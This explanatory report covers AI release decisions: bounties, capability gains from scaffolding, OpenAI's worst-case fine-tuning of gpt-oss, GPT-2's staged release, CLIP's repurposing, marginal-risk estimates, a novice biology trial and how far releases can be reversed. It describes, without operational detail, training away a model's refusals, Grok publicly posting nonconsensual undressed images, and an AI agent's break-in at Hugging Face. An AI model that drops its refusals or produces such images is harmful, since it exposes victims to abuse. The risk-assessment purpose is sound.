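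A jailbreak bounty measures how well a barrier holds against a threat the company has already named. Participants look for whatever earns the prize, so the bounty won't reveal new uses people have found for harmless answers. Twitter's open question about harms was better suited to finding such uses, though the entries are harder to judge fairly. Adafruit's bounty for a Kinect driver instead paid people to make a new use possible, and it gave Microsoft quick evidence of how many people wanted one.

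The timing of testing matters more for models with open weights. When OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new flaws in the smaller one. The findings could improve later models, but not the copies people had already downloaded. Testing before publication avoids this problem, but it limits testing to people the company trusts with the weights or with access to its servers.

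### How much cheap additions improve a model

A test before release measures what a model can do at that time. Users may later give it a web browser, write better prompts or fine-tune it, so a developer would like to know how large a margin to allow for these improvements.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues tried to estimate this in 2023, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed five types of addition: tools, prompting methods, programs that guide a model through a task (known as scaffolding), ways of choosing the best of several answers, and ways of generating better training data. Because researchers had measured these on different tests, Davidson and colleagues converted the results into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose that a model trained with an amount of computing C scores S(C) on a test, and that a calculator raises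 its score to T. The gain is the number g for which

```
S(g × C) = T
```

The calculator's gain, g, is how many times more training compute the developer would have needed to reach the same score without the calculator. If a model scores 60% alone and 70% with the calculator, and reaching 70% without it would take five times as much training compute, then g is 5.

Most of the additions had a gain of more than 5, and some had a gain of more than 20. Some required fine-tuning, which typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A developer that had tested only the plain model could therefore have seriously underestimated what its customers would soon be able to do with it. But Davidson and colleagues relied on other people's published results and ran no experiments. Researchers had usually tested each addition on the kind of task it was designed for, so a gain of 20 in arithmetic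 is little evidence of a similar gain in chemistry. Nor can anyone simply multiply the gains from several additions.

More recent evidence suggests that the margin depends on how much the developer has already improved the model. In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 had improved its performance as an agent about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's own changes to prompts and tools added much less.

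Researchers at OpenAI asked the larger gpt-oss model the same question many times and took the most common answer, a well-known method of choosing among answers. This did not improve the model's scores on either of two biology tests (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

By 2025 developers were training their models to reason at length and use tools before release, which built in much of what users had previously added themselves. This probably leaves less room for cheap improvements of the kinds that Davidson and colleagues reviewed. New kinds are still possible, and a developer would do better to measure the gain on its own model than to rely on a figure from 2023.

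### Testing a deliberately worsened copy

Earlier developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often their models refused dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train a model to stop refusing. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI therefore made harmful versions of gpt-oss-120b before the company decided whether to release it.

The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They simulated this attacker using OpenAI's best training methods. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to almost zero without making it less capable. Then they trained it further in computer security and in biology, giving it a web browser for the biology training. They kept these versions private and published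 only a general description of the method.

OpenAI compared the worsened copy with other open-weight models and with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The worsened copy scored lower than o3 overall in OpenAI's own tests. In tests by SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with a browser. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

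OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, before the company published the weights, its safety advisory group reviewed the work and agreed that even the worsened copy was below the High level. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

This is a much better test than counting refusals, because it measures what an attacker could get from the model and not how the model behaves when nobody has tampered with it. It was also more informative than a threat model, since it replaced opinions about what fine-tuning might achieve with measurements. But it has several weaknesses:

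- Wallace and colleagues did not train the rival open-weight models in the same way, so they underestimated what those models could do at worst. The comparison therefore probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was.
- Most of the biology tests consisted of harmless questions that require similar knowledge. A high score doesn't prove that someone could carry out an attack, and a low score may partly reflect the choice of questions.
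- The attacker had the methods of mid-2025. The weights remain available to people with later methods.
- OpenAI designed the test, ran most of it and made the decision, although it had an interest in publishing.

The study was also limited to kinds of harm that OpenAI had named in advance. The company tracks three, and Wallace and colleagues set aside one, a model's ability to improve AI itself, because they judged gpt-oss to be far from a high level. Developers can train a worsened copy only for a use that someone has already thought of. The method therefore helps them foresee how severe a known misuse could be, but threat modelling and outsiders still have to identify which misuses to test.

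The test is also too expensive for a university group releasing a small model, though a company that publishes frontier models can afford the seven-figure cost. The group could still do the cheaper part, which is to remove the model's refusals and see what it does without them, because removing refusals takes comparatively little training.

### GPT-2 as an early trial

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the largest versions. It feared people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI published the model in four steps over nine months.

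| Month in 2019 | Size of the version, in parameters | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The announcement, with a list of possible misuses |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, for research on detection and bias |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the release |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

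Between steps, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. It divided possible attackers into three groups: unskilled people, programmers who could build a tool for something like spam, and well-funded organisations such as state agencies. It also gave four research institutions early access so they could study misuse, detection, bias and readers' reactions.

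OpenAI's monitoring found very little evidence of misuse. Some people discussed misusing GPT-2, apparently because of the news coverage, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussions had declined by mid-May. OpenAI found a few explicit plans for misuse, but no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. Programmers had built GPT-2 bots for Reddit and Discord, which could have been used for harmless or malicious purposes. OpenAI also knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

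Beneficial uses of GPT-2 were easier to find than harmful ones. People used it to complete computer code, correct grammar, write poetry and run text games, and they built a prototype for answering medical questions. OpenAI cited this variety as a reason for releasing the larger versions.

The absence of visible misuse is weak evidence that GPT-2 was safe. Forums are a good place to look for unskilled attackers, but state agencies don't announce their plans there, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was an even chance that some skilled group was misusing GPT-2, and that OpenAI's monitoring would have revealed this one time in ten. After nine months without a discovery, the chance of such misuse would still be about 47%.

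The evidence is also weaker because the final report came out with the largest version, so most of the monitoring covered smaller ones. No one can tell whether the delay prevented misuse or whether there would have been little anyway. Salesforce released CTRL, a model slightly larger than the biggest GPT-2, all at once in September 2019, but one comparison over two months is not enough to show whether the delay mattered. Students at Brown University also published a similar model before OpenAI finished its release, partly to show that others could reproduce the work, so OpenAI did not fully control the schedule.

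OpenAI learned more from its partners' experiments than from the forums. Kreps and McCain at Cornell University had GPT-2 continue the opening of a real *New York Times* article, chose the most readable results, and showed them to people as news stories. About 66% found the 355-million version's stories credible, compared with around 75% for the two larger versions, roughly the same as for real articles. A later experiment with less selection confirmed that the last increase in size made less difference than the one before. Comparing versions of different sizes therefore gave OpenAI useful evidence for deciding whether to publish the largest one.

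Results on detection were more mixed. OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the largest version of GPT-2 about 95% of the time, but a simpler detector's accuracy fell from 88% for the smallest version to 74% for the largest. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that fine-tuning GPT-2 on extremist writing made its text much harder for an existing detector to catch.

The list of misuses has held up well since 2019. Wallace and colleagues cite reports of attackers using language models to write phishing messages and malicious code. OpenAI correctly predicted the kinds of misuse but was unsure about the scale. In its 2019 report, it warned that an easy interface might let unskilled people misuse language models, but said it was hard to predict when this would happen. ChatGPT, the first such interface to reach a mass audience, came out three years later.

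Developers also have a better way to find misuse when they host the model, because they can search its records. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had closed accounts belonging to five covert influence campaigns, including some from Russia, China and Iran, and that none seemed to have gained much of an audience. OpenAI could not observe skilled groups like these in 2019, but it found these campaigns because they were using its hosted models. For a model with open weights, the developer still has to rely mostly on public traces, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, so testing before publication is more important for open weights than for hosted models.

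## Marginal contribution: how much one release adds

OpenAI compared its worsened copy of gpt-oss with rival models because a dangerous ability matters less if attackers can already get it elsewhere. The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds to what would have happened anyway:

```
marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it
```

Suppose fraudsters succeed at 1,000 email scams a month and a new language model would raise that to 1,050. The model's marginal risk is 50 scams a month, even if the fraudsters use it for all 1,050. The figure can be negative, for instance if the model helps spam filters more than it helps fraudsters.

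If N people attempt something harmful, a share p of them succeed, and each success does damage D, the expected harm is N × p × D. A release can raise any of the three factors. Tests of a model's knowledge mostly concern p, so evaluators can easily overlook a release that leads many more people to try.

### Six steps for one threat

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposes six steps for estimating the marginal risk of open weights. The assessor first identifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The assessor then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place, such as spam filters and laws. The next two steps are to present evidence that open models add to the risk and to assess how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Finally, the assessor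 states the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues used these steps to check seven earlier studies of misuse, on threats ranging from phishing to biological weapons, and found six incomplete. The incomplete studies may still be accurate, but on their own they couldn't show that open models had made anything worse. The November 2026 *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* still criticizes most evaluations for failing to compare models systematically with what is already available.

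Using the six steps, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the same models. They made that judgement in early 2024, more than two years before the AI agent's break-in at Hugging Face, so it needs new evidence before anyone reuses it. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. The image generators behind this second judgement drew partly on a model that could not generate images.

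### How hobbyists made CLIP draw

In January 2021 OpenAI announced two models together, as DeepLearning.AI's article *Tell Me a Picture* reported. DALL-E produced pictures from written descriptions, and CLIP measured how well a picture matched a text. OpenAI withheld DALL-E but published CLIP's weights. The paper that introduced CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), presents it as a test of whether training on vast amounts of web data would make vision models as flexible as language models. CLIP could sort photographs into categories a user typed in, without further training.

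CLIP has two halves, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. OpenAI trained them on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, so that a picture and its caption got similar lists and mismatched pairs got different ones. To label a photograph, CLIP compares its list with the lists for "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat" and so on, and picks the closest.

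Other researchers had already published generators, programs that turn a list of numbers, z, into a picture, but users had little control over what the picture showed. Hobbyists used CLIP to find a z that produced the picture they wanted. Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *VQGAN-CLIP*, describe the method, which starts from random values and repeats these steps 400 times:

```
1. picture  = generator(z)
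2. distance = how far CLIP places the picture from the text
3. change z slightly, in the direction that reduces the distance
```

Only z changes, so neither network needs more training. The corrections from a single picture were erratic, so the program made many cropped, flipped and recoloured copies and averaged the results. Step 3 depends on having CLIP's weights, because the program traces the distance back through the network to find which change to z would reduce it. If OpenAI had offered CLIP only as a hosted service that returned a score, the hobbyists would have had to search by trial and error, which is much slower.

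*Alien Dreams*, an essay on the blog of a student machine learning group at Berkeley, records how quickly people repurposed CLIP. OpenAI published it on 5 January, and people were using it to steer image generators a day later. Within a couple of weeks, a programmer using the name advadnoun had released The Big Sleep, which turned phrases into pictures. In April, advadnoun and Katherine Crowson switched to VQGAN, a newer generator from Heidelberg University. When OpenAI published the part of DALL-E that converts pictures to and from a compact code, advadnoun posted art made with it and CLIP in less than eight hours.

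The pictures were dreamlike and less precise than the examples OpenAI had shown from DALL-E. VQGAN and CLIP together had 227 million parameters, about a fiftieth of DALL-E's 12 billion. Crowson and colleagues asked people to rate how well pictures matched 12 descriptions. Their own pictures averaged 4.6 out of 5, and those from the best of three smaller public models related to OpenAI's generators averaged 3.3. But the researchers chose the descriptions themselves and couldn't get permission to study the full models, so the test doesn't show how close their pictures came to those from the models OpenAI was withholding.

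Specialists could probably have foreseen this use. In 2015, Google's DeepDream made pictures by altering an image until it strongly activated part of a network trained to classify photographs. OpenAI used CLIP to pick DALL-E's best pictures, and changing a picture to improve its score is a short step from choosing one by its score. OpenAI's Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues wrote in *Evaluating CLIP* (August 2021) that such models had a "wide and unpredictable domain of uses", but the art was already widespread on Twitter by then.

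The generators were already public and CLIP supplied the missing part, so almost none of this art would have been made without it. CLIP's release probably added almost no harm at that stage, since hardly anyone would mistake one of these pictures for a photograph.

### From CLIP to Stable Diffusion

Stability AI and its partners released Stable Diffusion in August 2022. The model starts with random noise and removes some at each step until a picture remains. Each step uses the user's description, which the first version converted into lists of numbers with CLIP's text encoder. Stable Diffusion could produce convincing photographs of things that had never happened, and it ran on an ordinary gaming graphics card.

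CLIP also helped prepare the training data. LAION, a nonprofit that compiled the captioned pictures, had used CLIP to remove those whose captions didn't match.

Even so, the CLIP weights that had made nearly all the difference in January 2021 were replaceable less than two years later. Google's Imagen, announced in May 2022, processed descriptions using T5, a language model that Google had published years earlier. Version 2 of Stable Diffusion, released that November, replaced OpenAI's text encoder with one that LAION had trained using the method OpenAI had described. If OpenAI had withheld CLIP's weights, a program like Stable Diffusion would probably have arrived some months later, perhaps with slightly worse pictures.

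An assessor working through the six steps in January 2021 would have had trouble with the first one, because hardly anyone was thinking of CLIP as a step towards fake sexual photographs. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't account for risks nobody has thought of. By 2024 they could fill in every step for generators like Stable Diffusion:

| Step | Sexual images of real people made without consent |
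|---|---|
| Threat | Individuals and online groups target people they know as well as public figures |
| Existing risk | People had long used Photoshop and face-swapping programs, and one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 such images |
| Existing defences | The older software was already widespread, but platforms could take images down, and the nonprofit Stop NCII coordinated removals |
| Added risk | People can fine-tune open models to depict a particular person, and non-experts can easily use the result |
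| Ease of defence | It is too late to stop the general models from spreading, but sites can remove versions made for abuse, and the images themselves |
| Assumptions | People will go on misusing existing models even if future ones are safer, and some will share images on encrypted or anonymous services |

The risk was already serious, but making a convincing fake used to take skill or a specialised tool. Kapoor and colleagues considered the added risk large because open models made this much easier.

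### Abusive imagery of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it, first saw AI-generated examples in spring 2023. According to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), its analysts assessed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024.

Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the IWF found 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025. Another total for 2025 differs slightly, but the monthly rate nearly tripled by either count. Children are also reporting more faked images of themselves. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* puts the number at 420 in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, though some of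 these images may come from ordinary editing software.

These figures leave little doubt that the problem is growing, but they don't measure marginal risk. Analysts can count only what they find, so a change in where they look can change the total. The IWF also notes that AI-generated material is still a comparatively small share of the abuse material it handles. And the totals combine images from every kind of model, so nobody can use them to work out how many would exist if Stability AI had never published Stable Diffusion.

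The evidence for how open weights contribute is better. Offenders can cheaply fine-tune a generator on a small number of photographs to depict a particular child, including one whose abuse others have already recorded. To do this, they need either the weights or a host that allows it. Newer applications combine several tools that offenders once had to assemble themselves, so offenders need less and less technical skill.

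### Grok

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, available inside the social network X. Around the start of 2026, users began asking it to undress people in photographs that others had posted, and Grok posted the results publicly on X. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation in January. It cited reports of undressed images of people and "sexualised images of children", according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X replied that it would treat people who used Grok to make illegal content as if they had uploaded it.

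Grok was a hosted product, and the kind of picture it made was not new. Anyone with a gaming graphics card and some patience could already make such pictures with downloaded models, and apps for undressing people in photographs also existed. An assessor who compared only what the tools could do would have put Grok's marginal risk near zero.

That would have been a serious mistake. Grok made N larger because users had nothing to install or fine-tune and already had the photographs in front of them. It made D larger because a fake could appear under the victim's post, where friends and colleagues would see it. The undressing apps already had the kind of simple interface that Solaiman and colleagues warned about, but Grok combined one with a very large audience.

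As the host, xAI could have blocked edits to photographs of real people or removed the feature for everyone at once, but such control prevents harm only if the company uses it. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had still found explicit content on Grok, despite xAI's promises to improve. In October, Ofcom (2026) published a further update on its own investigation. Grok's case supports Kapoor and colleagues' earlier warning against assuming that closed models are inherently safer.

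### A laboratory trial with novices

An image generator does nearly all the work of making a fake picture. A language model can give advice on biology, but a person still has to do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much that advice helps.

The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly split them into two groups. Both groups could use the internet. One group of 76 had no access to language models, while the other 77 could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Everyone first got four hours of training in using language models. From June to August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, where they worked alone,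 with goals but no instructions. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each came from.

The five tasks were measuring small amounts of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together they resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues announced in advance that the main result would be the share of people who completed the middle three.

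| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The group with models did slightly worse on the main result, but the difference was one person, which is too small to mean anything. The difference in growing cells was just short of statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions (P = 0.025), though that comparison leaves out everyone who gave up.

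Other results also suggest a modest benefit. The group with models successfully grew cells about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). They designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

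The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a delicate movement from a video than from a written description.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their null result proves little. They had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to complete the core tasks. Because actual completion rates were so low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result is compatible with anything from a large reduction to a 2.6-fold increase in the completion rate.

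The trial also differed from a real attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and didn't ask participants to combine the tasks into one project. Two in five participants with access to models never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, so more skilled users might have got more help. The trial is a useful measurement of what novices gained at the time, but models have improved a great deal since August 2025 and novices might gain more now.

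The trial measured a change in p for novices, but not how many people would try or how much a trained biologist would gain. It also compared access to all the leading models with access to the internet alone. One company's release adds less than the measured change if its rivals' models are already available.

A simple calculation shows why models can add much more to image abuse than to laboratory work. Suppose a project has three stages, and a novice has a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of completing them. The chance of finishing the project is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 4.5%. Advice that makes the first stage certain raises this only to 5%, but advice that doubles the chance at the last stage raises it to 9%. For fake photographs, the hardest stage used to be making the picture look real, which image generators now do. In the trial, however, the models were least reliable on some of the hardest work.

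### Small additions that add up

A developer can show that its release adds little and still contribute to a large increase in harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice the water slowly heating up. Suppose there are now 1,000 scams a month, each new model raises the number by 3%, and every developer treats anything under 5% as negligible. Each developer would then judge its own release negligible, while the number of scams would keep growing with every release.

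| Releases so far | Scams a month | Added by the latest release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,030 | 3% | 3% |
| 12 | 1,426 | 3% | 43% |
| 24 | 2,033 | 3% | 103% |
| 48 | 4,132 | 3% | 313% |

Every developer passes its own test, yet scams double after 24 releases and quadruple after 48.

One remedy is to also compare each new release with a fixed baseline, such as the number of scams in a particular year. This would reveal the doubling, but it wouldn't give any one developer a way to undo it. Withholding the 24th model would reduce the number of scams only from 2,033 to 1,974. Someone with authority over all the developers would have to limit the total, or the victims would need better defences.

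Small additions don't always accumulate like this. If banks and spam filters cut scams by 2% after every release, there would be about 1,250 a month after 24 releases, a 25% increase instead of 103%. And a dozen equally capable models may add hardly more than the first did, because a fraudster needs only one. The objection is strongest when each model is a little better than the last and defences don't improve.

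### When rivals release too

The level of harm without a release also depends on what other companies do. Suppose two companies each have a model that would lead to 100 extra scams a month, and releasing both would do no more damage than releasing one. Each company expects the other to release its model, so each calculates that its own release adds nothing. Both release, and neither company has counted any of the 100 extra scams a month that result. The same error occurs with combinations of replaceable parts.

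A company can avoid much of this problem by estimating the probability that somebody else will release, instead of assuming that they will. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that its rival will release, its own release adds an expected 30 scams a month. If the rival is certain to release, but not for six months, going first adds 600 scams over that period. The best open models trail the best closed ones by several months, so a leading developer deciding whether to publish its weights often faces this kind of choice. If it waits, defenders can use the delay to prepare.

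The rival's plans may also depend on the company's decision. Publishing a strong model puts pressure on competitors to publish theirs, and holding back may make it easier for them to wait. A fair estimate therefore can't treat the rest of the industry as fixed. It also shouldn't include the company's own earlier releases in the baseline, or the company could excuse each model by pointing to the one before.

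A release's measured contribution also depends on which existing models it is compared with. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones. This is a sensible way to decide where testing is most urgent, but the bar rises whenever the best closed models improve. A closed model with the same score is also less useful to an attacker, because its host can refuse requests and close accounts. An open model could therefore score well below the best closed models and still add a lot to what people can do unsupervised. Because a comparison on release day doesn't settle the matter, the framework also tells developers to repeat their tests after any material change in training, tools or form of release.

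The benefits of a release should also be measured against what is already available. Kapoor and colleagues leave others to weigh those benefits against the risks. If a company says its model adds no danger because rivals already offer the same thing, it should accept that users could get most of the benefit from those rivals too. The model may still offer a lower price, more privacy or some competition for a dominant supplier. In January 2021 CLIP had no good public substitute, so nearly everything artists made with it that spring depended on OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

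## Reversibility: what can be undone after release

A release is reversible to the extent that the maker can later change or withdraw what people already have. OpenAI could have taken CLIP's weights off its website at any time in 2021, but hobbyists who had already downloaded them could have kept using them to make pictures. Reversibility matters most when a maker has little idea how people will use its component, because it will have to deal with any unexpected problems after the release.

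### What the maker can still change

The table ranks components by how easily a maker can take an ability away from someone who wants to keep it, starting with the easiest.

| Component | What the maker can still change | What it can't change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted product | Everything, for all users at once | Answers and pictures that users have saved | GPT-4 |
| Device that takes updates | Any feature that software controls | Devices whose owners refuse the update | PlayStation 3 |
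| Device that doesn't | The next version, and how many more it makes | Every unit already sold | A Kinect running on Hector Martin's driver |
| Published code | The next version | Every copy | ArduPilot |
| Published weights | The next model | Every copy, including ones that people have fine-tuned | CLIP |

A device that takes no updates ranks above published code because nobody can copy it for free. Microsoft stopped making the Kinect in 2017, and the number in working order can only have fallen since then. Weights rank below code mainly because corrections reach fewer users. ArduPilot users usually want the latest version because it may prevent a crash. People who have fine-tuned a model have less reason to switch to a corrected one, since they would have to repeat the fine-tuning and the correction may protect others rather than them.

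The order changes when users want the correction. A security fix for a popular program can reach most of its users within weeks, while a device that can't be updated keeps its flaw for as long as it is in use.

A company can change a hosted product within hours. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers within days because so many people complained. But some effects remain even after a company withdraws a hosted feature. Switching off Grok's image editing, for example, would not have deleted the pictures people had already saved.

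### Linux on the PlayStation 3

When Sony launched the PlayStation 3 in 2006, owners could install Linux and use the console as an ordinary computer. Its processor, like a graphics card, was good at parallel arithmetic. In 2009, the US Air Force Research Laboratory in Rome, New York, bought 336 consoles and linked them into a cluster that could do 53 trillion calculations a second. *Air Force may suffer collateral damage from PS3 firmware update* (Webster, 2010) reports that the laboratory then sought 2,200 more. It later cut the order to 1,700 and awarded a contract for $663,000, about $390 a console, on 6 January 2010.

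Less than three months later, Sony's *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (2010) announced that an update on 1 April would remove the option to install another operating system. The notice cited "security concerns" without explaining them. In January, the hacker George Hotz had announced a way to get into protected parts of the console from Linux, and Webster thought Sony was trying to protect copyrighted content.

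Owners who refused the update lost access to Sony's online network and to any new game or Blu-ray disc that required the latest software. People who had bought the console for both Linux and online games had to give up one.

The Air Force was better placed than these owners because its consoles were not connected to Sony's network, so they kept their old software and still ran Linux. Broken consoles were harder to replace. According to Techdirt's *Air Force PS3 Supercomputer Screwed By Sony Killing Off Linux Support* (2010), the laboratory complained that consoles came back from repair with the new software. The slimmer model that Sony had been selling since September 2009 had never supported Linux.

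The laboratory finished its larger cluster, called Condor, later that year. *AFRL to hold ribbon cutting for Condor supercomputer* (Littell, 2010) lists 1,760 PlayStation 3 processors and 168 graphics processors. Three weeks later, *PlayStation 3 supercomputer can read, correct input* (Graham, 2010) reported 1,716 consoles, 44 fewer. Each of Condor's servers controlled 22 consoles, so the first count may include two groups that the second leaves out.

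Condor cost about $2 million and could do about 500 trillion calculations a second. Mark Barnell, who directed the project, told Graham that the cheapest comparable supercomputers cost $50 million to $80 million. Littell reported a smaller saving, of 10 to 20 times, but either figure explains why the Air Force accepted the drawbacks of game consoles. Researchers planned to use Condor for tasks such as sharpening radar images and restoring text with missing characters.

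Sony's update therefore removed Linux from the consoles of people who wanted to keep playing online, while the feature's largest known customer kept it. The update may also have made the security problem worse. In December 2010, a group called fail0verflow showed how to run unauthorised software on the console, and said hackers had taken little interest in it until Sony removed Linux.

Owners filed seven lawsuits between April and June 2010. One judge dismissed the combined case, an appeals court partly revived it, and another judge refused to approve a first settlement. In June 2018, the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved a $3.75 million settlement in *In Re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation* (2018). Sony admitted no wrongdoing, and each owner with a valid claim could receive up to $65. The lawyers received $1.25 million, which left enough to pay about 38,000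 people in full, before administrative costs. The settlement covered only consoles bought for household use, so the Air Force had no claim.

### Nvidia's limit on mining

In February 2021, during a severe shortage of gaming cards, Nvidia tried to restrict one use of its cards while leaving the rest alone. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the driver for the new RTX 3060 would recognise the calculation used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and slow it to about half speed. Nvidia also introduced separate mining processors, which had no display outputs and so were no use to gamers. Wuebbling acknowledged that people kept finding new applications for Nvidia's chips, such as weather simulation and robotics, and counted mining as one of them.

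The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February. On 16 March, 19 days later, Nvidia admitted that it had accidentally published a driver that removed the card's Ethereum mining limit in some configurations, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Confirms It Accidentally Unlocked RTX 3060 Ethereum Mining*. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060* judged that this came too late to keep miners away from the card.

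Nvidia then put the limit on other newly made gaming cards. The limit partly held until about May 2022, when miners regained full speed on most of these cards. They had little time left to profit, because Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September.

Nvidia dropped the limit about a month later. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) tested the new driver on an RTX 3080 Ti, and the card's mining speed rose from 75 million to 103 million attempts a second. PC Gamer also found that mining lost money even at the higher speed, so TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) seems unlikely to be right in calling the change a last-ditch effort to clear old stock.

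It is hard to tell whether the limit got more cards to gamers, because the shortage had other causes and miners' demand rose and fell with the price of Ethereum. A limit that works for even a few months can be useful if the problem is temporary, as this one was. It would be much less useful against a problem such as stalking, which will continue after the limit fails.

### DJI's no-fly zones

DJI, a Chinese company, is the world's largest drone maker. In 2013 it began programming its drones not to fly near airports, and it added other zones after a drone crashed on the White House lawn. No law required these restrictions. According to DroneXL (2025), Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, explained to *The Verge* that drones had reached ordinary shops before regulators were ready for them.

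On 13 January 2025, DJI turned the no-fly zones in its US apps into warnings. Someone flying towards an airport or a nuclear power plant would see an alert, but the drone would no longer stop. DJI (2025) argued that under aviation rules the operator has final responsibility, and that regulators now had better ways to enforce those rules. One is Remote ID, which makes a drone broadcast the equivalent of a number plate.

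In a second statement, DJI added more practical reasons. A pilot who had received instant approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still had to apply to DJI and wait for someone to review the application, which could hold up rescue services. DJI's zones around airports also didn't always match the FAA's. The company had made the same change in parts of Europe a year earlier and reported no evidence of increased risk there, though it gave no figures.

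Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, objected that substantial evidence showed the automatic limits had made flying safer, and worried most about pilots who don't know the rules. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) also pointed out that owners of drones under 250 grams can switch off Remote ID, so the police may have no easy way to find them.

Days before the change, a DJI drone of this size hit a plane fighting the Los Angeles wildfires, damaging its wing and temporarily grounding it. The collision is good evidence of the damage a small drone can do, but it is little evidence of the effect of lifting the limits, because DJI hadn't lifted them yet.

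DJI also described the old system as educational, which understates what it did, since the software could stop a pilot with official permission from flying. The complaint about rescue services is strong, but DJI could have addressed it by exempting them. The limits did the most good with careless beginners, who are also the most likely to ignore a warning.

Regulators sometimes try to reverse a release too. In August 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission proposed banning DJI drones with laser scanners, thermal cameras or aerosol systems, including models it had already approved (Popa, 2026, *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved*).

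### Why owners accept an update

PlayStations, graphics cards and drones share a row in the table because they all take updates, but their makers had very different amounts of control. Sony could put pressure on anyone who wanted to play online, but not on the Air Force. A miner with a working driver could keep using it. DJI's pilots had to choose to install the change, and most had good reason to, since it gave them more freedom. If DJI wanted to bring the limits back, the pilots it was most worried about would be the least likely to install the update.

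An update can take a capability away only if owners also need something that the maker still supplies. Apple has this kind of control over AirTags, which can't report their location without its network. A company that expects unwelcome uses could make its product depend on its servers to gain the same control. But the company could then also remove features that buyers like, as Sony did, and the product may stop working if the servers close.

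### Why open licences are hard to revoke

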